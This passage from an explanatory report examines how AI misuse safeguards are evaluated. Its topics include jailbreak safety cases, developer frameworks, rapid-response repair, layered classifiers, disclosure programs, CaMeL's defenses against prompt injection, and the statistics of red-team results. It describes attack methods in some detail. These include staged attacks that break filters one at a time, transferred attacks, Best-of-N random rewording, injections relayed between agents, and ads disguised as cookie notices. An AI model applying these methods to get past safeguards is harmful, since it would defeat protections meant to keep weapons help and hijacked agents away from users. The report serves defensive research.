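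### The objection that persistence is a guess

Critics can fairly object that the estimate of how many people would persist rests on judgment. Red-teamers are poor evidence because the company pays them to continue, and people who give up on a crime rarely leave a record. Clymer and colleagues list expert assessment as the only evidence for four parts of their case: that the requests are representative, and that the uplift model's assumptions, its numbers, and the simulation's assumptions are conservative.

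They reply that the uplift model is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution whenever the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. A company can also choose pessimistic numbers, but they warn that too much pessimism would lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. For example, if a company multiplies five estimates together and doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times its best guess.

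The reply is good as far as it goes. A company that releases a model has already assumed that few enough people will persist, and to use the uplift model it has to write that assumption down, where others can dispute it. The uplift model can also make the experts' job easier. In the invented example, they only need to judge whether at least 75% of people would give up, rather than whether exactly 90% would. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* has a similar aim in examining what thresholds developers can set on measurements of safeguards.

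But if the experts' estimates range from 50% to 95%, the example gives anywhere from 10 successes to 1, and the limit is 5. The model then can't be used to decide whether to release. Experience won't resolve the question soon either, because the worst harms are rare. Suppose a company expects one disaster per century and the true rate is one per decade. It would still have about a 60% chance of seeing none in the first five years, and might take that as confirmation of its estimate.

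Sometimes a company doesn't need to estimate persistence. Clymer and colleagues point out that if evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, experts can easily judge that jailbreaking isn't worth the trouble. Such a safety case is much less exposed to the objection. But experts have needed only a few hours to break recent models, which is probably too little time to support a case like this unless bans and patches add a great deal.

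### What developers' frameworks require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of these policies describe what safeguards must achieve, mostly without giving numbers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, describes the attacker in the most detail. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because of the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a jailbreak that works once and that the company patches the next day would not necessarily violate this standard.

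For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, Anthropic raises the standard so that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities, and says it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. Tests could in principle show whether a safeguard meets a standard like this, because it limits the attacker's resources, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hours of resistance would be enough.

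These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone. For known weapons, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red-teaming, bounties and other measures. This sets a minimum by comparison with an older product, not by expected harm as the safety case does. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard here too, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Earlier versions of its policy were stricter in one respect, because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

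OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for misuse "super vague" and finds it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still using the framework when it classified Astra in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. This has much the same effect as the rising baseline in the uplift model.

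In version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta says it would deploy a model that substantially contributes to a threat once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". It also promises to show outsiders that these safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting the method of Clymer and colleagues, at least as an aim. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers say they want to build safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". These are cases for continuing to train a model, and they have to address the model's own behavior as well as its users'. OpenAI doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

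The companies word their requirements so differently that an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard that satisfies one would satisfy another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research center GovAI, says that "there is no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective". It proposes principles for a shared standard, including that results should be comparable across companies. A common way of testing would let a regulator compare one company's seven hours with another's. The regulator would still have to decide how much expected harm to accept and rely on experts to estimate how many people seven hours would stop.

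## The case for relying less on pre-release tests: monitoring, repair and guarantees by design

People who doubt that failed attacks show a safeguard is secure and people who measure the effort needed to break it interpret red-team results differently, but both judge a safeguard largely by how well it withstands testers' attacks. Two other groups rely less on those tests. Advocates of monitoring and repair assume that someone will break any safeguard after release, so they focus on detecting and fixing breaks. Advocates of guarantees by design want limits that hold whatever the attacker writes.

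GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example for advocates of repair. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks on the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) nevertheless mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has no reason to play down its test.

### How quick repair works

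Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent by disguising the request as part of a school play. The live classifier misses it. The company keeps logs, however, and a slower, more careful model that reads them overnight flags the conversation. The company then responds:

1. Staff confirm the break and suspend the account.
2. A language model takes the one disguised request and writes a thousand more in the same style, on many forbidden subjects.
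3. Engineers retrain the classifier on these imitations, along with ordinary requests so that it doesn't start blocking those too.
4. The new classifier goes live. It should now catch the school-play disguise even on subjects that nobody has yet tried it with.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* after noting that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defenses within hours of release. They call the second step jailbreak proliferation.

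Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six existing kinds of jailbreak, including one that puts requests into code and one that steers a conversation toward a forbidden topic over many turns. They gave each defense a few successful examples of every kind, then attacked it with new examples of the same kinds and with variants it had not seen, such as a different code.

The best of five defenses retrained a classifier that screens users' requests. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the fresh examples and more than 15 on the variants, averaged over three models. Much of this drop came from the imitations. Using all of them rather than none cut the success rate across both sets of attacks from about 12% to 1.3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though this may partly be because the training and test data drew on the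 same collection of harmless queries.

The gap between the factors of 240 and 15 matters because an attacker who is blocked will change the disguise. Even the factor of 15 probably overstates the protection against such an attacker. Peng and colleagues tested the repaired system in a static evaluation, using variants chosen in advance, so nobody searched for one that the retrained classifier would miss. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique may design attacks around it.

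The benchmark also supplies the defense with examples of successful jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't have to find them. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, even if it can't do so while the model is answering. In a live product, a reply that gets past the first check may also get past the second, and the company would then not notice the jailbreak or learn from it.

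### When repair is fast enough

Repair helps most when finding a new jailbreak takes longer than fixing the old one. If an attacker needs a day to find a jailbreak and the company needs a week to block it, she has a working jailbreak seven days out of eight. If the company needs only a day, she has a working jailbreak half the time. If she needs a week and the company needs a day, she has one only one day in eight. This assumes that each jailbreak is as hard to find as the last. Fast repair still adds little to a safeguard that is very easy to break.

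Peng and colleagues add that repair suits failures that each do little damage. Clymer and colleagues also encountered this limit in their safety case.

### Attacking the layers one at a time

A company that expects some attacks to succeed can also layer its safeguards so that getting past one is not enough. It might screen the request with a classifier, train the model to refuse, and screen the reply with another classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI guarded Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with layers of this kind. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study by FAR.AI and UK AISI researchers, measured how much protection such layers add.

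McKenzie and colleagues built their own layered system around a small open model, Qwen3-14B. They favored the defense by setting its classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than customers would tolerate. On a set of requests with no legitimate use, none of the existing attacks they tried got past the best version. They then developed an attack on each layer and combined them. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, counting a request as a success if at least one of 40 rewordings worked.

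An attacker needs far fewer tries to get past two filters if she can work on them one at a time. Suppose each filter lets through one disguise in 1,000, independently of the other. Guessing blindly, she needs about a million tries to get past both. If the refusals reveal which filter blocked the request, she can spend about 1,000 tries on one filter, keep what worked, and spend another 1,000 on the other. The tries needed for each filter then add up instead of multiplying. Claude Opus 4 did reveal which component had blocked a request, and McKenzie and colleagues could infer it for GPT-5. They report finding weaknesses in both products by attacking components separately.

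McKenzie and colleagues also prepared an attack on a substitute system with different classifiers and transferred it to the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. Preparing it took 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 507 hours for the staged attack. It sent the target only 40 queries per request, so monitoring staff would have had little to notice. The attack did use some information from the target, because McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual classifiers. They say it would fail against a classifier that reads the reply as the model writes it.

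They still recommend layered defenses, because even the staged attack did worse against them than an existing attack did against the unprotected model. They advise making all refusals look alike, running every check even after one has failed so that response times don't show which one it was, and keeping the classifiers private and different from public ones. They trust hired red teams less, and warn that a time-limited exercise "could severely overestimate system security".

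### Bugs and bypasses

Software companies have long depended on outsiders to find their mistakes. Usually, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor gets a few months to fix it, and the researcher then publishes it. CERT/CC, an American coordination center, has handled such reports since 1988.

UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published in September 2025, considered how far this practice would work for AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies thought the bounties run by OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before opening a program, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work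 and that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer.

The agencies left open how a developer should fix a reported weakness. The answer is much clearer for ordinary software. If a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 letters, an engineer can find the line that copies the name and add a length check, and after that no long name can cause the crash. A jailbreak can't be traced to a line of code in this way. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that data rather than a programmer's logic shapes machine-learning models, so their flaws are often harder to pin down but can still be easy to exploit.

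The available repair is to retrain the model or a classifier on examples of the attack, as Peng and colleagues did. This blocks most attacks that resemble the examples but fewer of the less similar variants, and it may block some legitimate requests. Publishing a jailbreak after this repair is also riskier than publishing a repaired software bug, because it can lead readers to variants that still work.

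Some companies also cite the difficulty of repair as a reason for not taking jailbreak reports. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims are partly right, because a company can often block a known class quickly, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness that keeps producing new ones.

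### Who accepts reports

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons. To take part, researchers had to be admitted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's grading under a rubric they couldn't see. Anthropic, which relies on layers of defense, retained data and repair for Claude Fable 5, also opened a program for cyber jailbreaks of that model. This program pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

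Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. He and Gleave report jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better treatment of people who do so, but a wider survey also found gaps. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analyzed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure channel.

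A company without such a channel can still learn of breaks from its own logs, but it loses free reports from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company and publish how long the fixes took. The repair times would be especially useful, because the case for repair depends on speed, which outsiders currently have no good way to measure.

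### Guarantees against small changes

Unlike repair, which deals with an attack after it has worked, a guarantee rules out a defined class of attacks in advance. Image classifiers have had guarantees of this kind for years. *Randomized smoothing*, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), makes many copies of an image with random noise added to each, classifies them all and returns the most common category.

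If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't shift much. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies classified in the winning category, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies are classified as "truck", R is about 0.32.

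That distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A small color photograph has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by about 1.5/255 and stay within the distance, compared with the 8/255 that researchers usually allow on such images. The guarantee is that no change within that distance will alter the answer, whatever the attacker's skill or computing power, but the original answer may be wrong. The guarantee is also statistical, since the owner has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. Stronger noise widens the protected distance but makes the images harder to classify.

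*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends randomized smoothing to attackers who alter labels in the training data. In its general form, the guarantee still depends on a measure of distance between the original and altered versions.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, offers a guarantee against prompt injection that doesn't depend on how far an attacker's input is from the original. The language models are as easy to fool as before, but CaMeL limits what a fooled model can cause. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an outsider may have tampered with.

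1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It gives the notes to a separate, quarantined model, which can return a value such as an address but can't use any tools. The planning model never sees the notes or the returned value.
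3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. These tags, called capabilities, carry over to anything computed from the value.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against policies written in code. One policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

Willison had proposed separating the two models in 2023. The tags and policies are CaMeL's addition, and the table shows why it needs them.

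| What a planted line in the notes tries to do | One model does everything | Two separate models | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole inbox to a stranger | Can work | Can't work, because the program has no such step | Can't work |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | Can work | Can work | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
| Send Bob a different document | Can work | Can work | Can work if Bob may read that document |

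The first row illustrates the central property, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* The agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The notes may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but they can't add a step, even if the attacker knows the whole design and has unlimited tries, because the planning model wrote the program without reading her text.

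The policies provide the rest of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, states the underlying principle that if the system labels data as untrusted, changing that data can't influence any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee depends on having the right labels and checks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES, a related design, stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but that practical attacks succeeded when the checks were turned off.

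*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to rules about a whole plan, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. Its software checks the plan, which is written as a program, against these rules before the agent runs any of it, and sends a faulty plan back for repair.

### What CaMeL leaves open

Even a refused action can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about a simple agent that reads private notes and answers email. With CaMeL-style tags, the blocked reply reveals nothing about the notes, however the quarantined model behaves. But an attacker who can see the refused request and its contents can learn what the notes say. Seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

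Agents that work together can also undo each other's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one that managed the task, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database traveled inside the summary to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the managing agent as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan. (The experiment ran without data policies, to test control-flow integrity alone.)

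On Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% after they separated instructions from data in the messages between agents. Someone who saw only the 0.2% would have concluded that protecting each agent separately was nearly enough, and missed a vulnerability that the right injection can exploit.

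Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to restrict with policies. A policy can restrict an email's recipient, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it expected. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent followed its plan for cookie notices and clicked on it. Foerster and colleagues expect any defense against this trick to be probabilistic.

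CaMeL also depends on people to write its policies and respond to its requests for approval. Its designers acknowledge this burden, and Willison worries that users who face constant requests will start approving everything.

### The price in usefulness

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Because SecureClaw is a competing defense and the test used an adapted version of CaMeL, the 29 may understate what a well-tuned version can do. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which also proposes a rival defense, found that the median task with CaMeL took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as with no defense.

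The loss in usefulness varies with the design and the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that FIDES, with its policies enforced, completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o. With the checks turned off, its extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their own version tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. The loss remains large for computer use, where Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see.

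*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. It recommends building narrower agents that can't take consequential actions once they have read untrusted text.

### Why harmful answers have no such guarantee

CaMeL assumes the user is trustworthy, and Nikolaou and colleagues explicitly treat the user's prompt as trusted input. In a jailbreak, however, the user is the attacker. The planning model has to read the user's request to do anything, so the system cannot quarantine it.

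The forbidden outcome is also much harder to define. Code can check whether an email's recipient is on a list, but it can't check whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon, because that depends on the paragraph's meaning and on what the reader already knows and intends. A classifier can guess, but attackers can search for cases where it guesses wrong. They can also split a project into questions that each look innocent.

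Randomized smoothing doesn't help against jailbreaks either. It protects inputs within a small distance of a known one, and Rando and colleagues noted that jailbreaks have no such limit.

A guarantee by design is possible if the product does much less. A bank's assistant that can only choose among 200 prewritten answers will never explain how to make a nerve agent, however skilled the user. But people want general assistants because these assistants can say new things, so the companies that sell them have to rely on refusal training, classifiers and repair.

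### What red teams still do

Repair depends on a steady supply of jailbreaks, because each one that a friendly tester finds before an attacker does becomes training material. Testers also need to attack the repaired classifier knowing exactly how the company retrained it, which Peng and colleagues did not do. The monitoring needs testing too. A red-teamer could use a working jailbreak on the live product without warning the staff who read the logs, and record how long it takes anyone to notice.

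Advocates of guarantees need testers to check the assumptions behind the proof, rather than try thousands of wordings to see whether one can add a step to CaMeL's program. For example, the interpreter may contain a mistake, or a policy may treat a shared calendar as trusted although outsiders can edit it. Testers can also find out how often tired users approve a suspicious email.

Flaws like these are closer to ordinary bugs, and engineers can often repair them the same way. When Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent could pass an injection to another, they changed how the agents exchange data, without having to collect examples of the injections or train anything to recognize them.

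## Can a finite red team bound a larger attacker population?

Defenses still need testing, whether they are repaired after attacks or designed to give guarantees, and eventually a red team will report that it found nothing. Suppose 200 people attack a company's assistant before launch and none finds a universal jailbreak. The company expects 100,000 people to try after launch. People who distrust failed attacks as evidence and people who measure attackers' effort disagree about how much the company has learned about those 100,000, and part of their disagreement is about arithmetic.

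### The rule of three

If the testers are a random sample of the people who will attack later, everyone has the same chance *p* of success, and nobody's result affects anyone else's, then the chance that all *n* testers fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. These assumptions favor the company.

The company wants to know how large *p* could be without making the clean result a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something that happens less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of *p* that satisfies

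(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which FAR.AI used to calculate its $14,200 floor. For 200 testers the limit is 1.5%, or 1,500 people in a population of 100,000 attackers. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,500.

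The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were 1.5% or more, a team of 200 would find nothing at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1.5% also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Adding testers lowers the limit slowly. To reduce it to one expected success among 100,000 attackers, the company would need 300,000 testers, three times the number of attackers. Even one success may be too many if the person who finds a universal jailbreak posts it. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success at all is below 5%, the company would need nearly six million testers.

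An upper limit on the share of attackers who succeed can be correct without showing that a safeguard will hold. Based on the 183 people who failed in Anthropic's bounty, the limit is about 1.6% for similar participants. In the later public demonstration, 1 person in 339 succeeded, which is well under that limit but was enough to break the safeguard.

### A weakness that 200 people would miss

Suppose each attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A red team of 200 has a 98% chance (0.9999^200) of finding nothing. Among 50,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3% (1 − 0.9999^50,000), and on average five succeed.

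| Chance that one attacker succeeds | Team of 200 finds nothing | At least one of 50,000 attackers succeeds | Average number who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | practically certain | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | practically certain | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 5% | 0.05 |

A clean result is evidence against the first row, but it hardly helps the company distinguish the last three, where the risk of a break ranges from near certain to 5%.

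Engineers who certify software for aircraft and trains have long had this problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the often-quoted requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

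They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for a time *t₀* without failing. Their answer is that the chance of its surviving a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To establish a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours from testing alone, testers would need to observe a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about how to represent having no prior opinion, but feasible testing falls short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude, which is too much for that choice to make up.

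The same formula works with attackers in place of hours. If 200 testers have all failed to break the assistant, the chance that another 50,000 attackers all fail too is 200/50,200, or 0.4%. Someone who knew nothing else about the assistant should expect at least one of them to succeed.

Fixing each flaw as it turns up helps less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data for a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find and remove the most frequent faults first, which leaves them hunting for rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

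A bug bounty probably finds common jailbreaks first, much as software testing finds common faults first. The rare jailbreaks that remain are more dangerous than rare software faults, because attackers search for them, while ordinary users run into software faults by accident.

### What the rule assumes

Each of the three assumptions behind the rule fails in practice.

**The testers come from the same population as the attackers.** Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 future attackers are specialists who each have a 50% chance of success, and that nobody else has any chance. About 50 people will break the assistant. If the company recruits its 200 testers from ordinary users, they will all fail, and the 1.5% limit will be true of ordinary users.

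Hiring specialists is better. If 20 of them attacked this assistant, the chance that all would fail would be about one in a million. But if all 20 did fail against some other system, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of people like them would be 14%, because the team is so small. That limit also wouldn't apply to more skilled attackers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that software's measured reliability holds only for the environment in which it was tested.

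**The limit assumes that testers succeed or fail independently.** Testers who trained together and read the same forums will try many of the same things. If 200 testers try only 40 different approaches, the company has run roughly 40 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 7%.

Automated attackers can have this problem too. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a success rate for *N* tries can be taken at face value only if the tries are genuinely different. It recommends counting the distinct responses the model gave and dividing by *N*. A ratio near 1 is reassuring, while a ratio near 0 means the attacker mostly repeated itself.

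Testers who work separately can still miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program in the hope that their mistakes would differ. The combined versions were more reliable than single ones, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Part of the reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, if one tester doesn't think of a way to disguise an attack, the next tester is less likely to think of it.

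Attackers also aren't independent of each other, because they can share what works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. One attack template, with only the task changed, succeeded on 58% of the forbidden behaviors with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and CAISI saw the same pattern in a later contest. In its hijacking tests, CAISI found that attacks its team had developed on simulated office tasks also worked in the travel, chat and banking tasks. So if five people succeed, as in the example above, more may succeed by copying them.

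**The rule assumes that attackers don't learn.** It treats each attacker as a single trial with a fixed chance of success. Real attackers read a refusal, change something and try again, so their chances depend on how long they keep going. If each of the 200 testers spent 40 hours, the limit covers only an attacker's first 40 hours. Attack methods also improve. Davies says his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, and he expects other dedicated attackers to do the same.

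All three failures can make the calculated limit too low. It can also be too high if the testers were in a better position than the attackers will be.

### Hired testers and real attackers

Testers are worse off than real attackers in several ways:

- **Time.** A contract or contest ends after weeks. Attackers have as long as the product is on sale.
- **Numbers.** Even a large public contest draws a few thousand people.
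- **Pay.** A tester on a fixed fee gets the same money for a clean report as for a break. A bounty hunter earns at most the bounty, while a criminal may expect much more from the crime. Some of the most capable attackers wouldn't work for the company at any price it would offer.
- **Law.** Testers can't buy stolen accounts, threaten an employee or try their injections on strangers' inboxes.

In other ways they are better off:

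- **Inside information.** Davies's team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and fix attacks on their safeguards. An outsider has to work out how a safeguard operates by probing it.
- **Freedom from bans.** Nobody closes a tester's account after the tenth suspicious request.
- **Feedback.** Contestants on Gray Swan's platform saw at once how the agent had responded, could resubmit freely, and could appeal to a human judge.

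Whether testers or real attackers have the advantage depends on the attack. Someone trying to jailbreak a public chatbot can see all its output and open new accounts if she is banned. Her position is close to a tester's, but she has more time and can get help from strangers, so a test that finds no jailbreak probably understates the risk. An attacker trying to hijack one firm's private agent gets almost none of the feedback that red-teaming contestants get, so a contest probably overstates how often she would succeed.

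Organizers are trying to make tests more like real attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan has held its prompt-injection contest repeatedly since late 2025, and that a new three-week public bounty targets production agents, meaning models in the software that companies ship around them. The report calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though the company behind Beam is one of the sponsors. Testers in the bounty attack real products, as real attackers do, but they have a three-week limit that real attackers don't.

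### How success grows with the number of tries

The rule of three needs a count of people here, but most published data are counts of attempts. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Over the month, participants succeeded repeatedly against all 22 models.

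The organizers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, taking up to five for each pairing of a model and a forbidden behavior, and ran them on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviors with one try per behavior, and most models broke them on close to 100% with ten tries. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest.

Those figures describe an attacker who starts with the best attacks from almost 2,000 people, so a beginner should expect something much closer to the 3.4%. After a launch, beginners come first, and once their successful attacks circulate, everyone else can start from them.

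The number of attackers matters as well as the number of attempts. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, other contestants broke the scenarios that the best overall contestant failed to break.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of repetition more clearly, because a program made every try in the same way. It sent each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 altered tries, and 78% within 10,000. People checked the answers that the automatic judge had flagged, but an incomplete answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information. A run of 100 tries against GPT-4o cost only $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

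If all 159 requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.5% per try, and 10,000 tries would have succeeded almost every time. The measured rate after 10,000 tries was 78% because the requests differed in difficulty. Early tries succeed on the easy requests, leaving those that seldom or never work. Differences between tasks limited the success of CAISI's repeated hijacking attempts in the same way.

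So success grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, but it does keep growing. Hughes and colleagues found that a curve of this form fitted their data well:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here *N* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants they estimated for each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the text attack's success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

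Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve departs from a power law. In his model, each harmful request has its own average chance of success per try, and the logarithms of those chances follow a bell curve. As the number of tries grows, the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster and faster compared with a power law. A defender who extends a fixed power law from a small test would therefore underestimate a patient attacker, which may be part of why some of the 2024 forecasts were too low. Biroli fitted his model to data from up to 100 tries and predicted results at 10,000. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the commercial ones.

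Both methods forecast results for an attacker who keeps doing the same thing. Biroli says his model doesn't describe attacks that adjust to earlier responses. Those attacks mattered most in the record of broken defenses.

### Getting more out of failed attempts

The rule of three uses very little information because it counts each attempt only as a success or a failure, even though some failures come much closer to succeeding than others. A request that the model would answer once in 50 times and one that it would answer once in a billion will usually both count as failures if the tester sends each once.

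Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the difference. They call the chance that a request produces the harmful output its elicitation probability. A developer can often calculate this for a particular output from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the output to appear. The method then has three steps:

1. Generate a set of requests, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability of each.
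2. Take the ten highest.
3. Use the rate at which the top values rise with the size of the set to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

The prediction relies on a pattern in extreme values. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in *n* reaches, −ln Q(n) should shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

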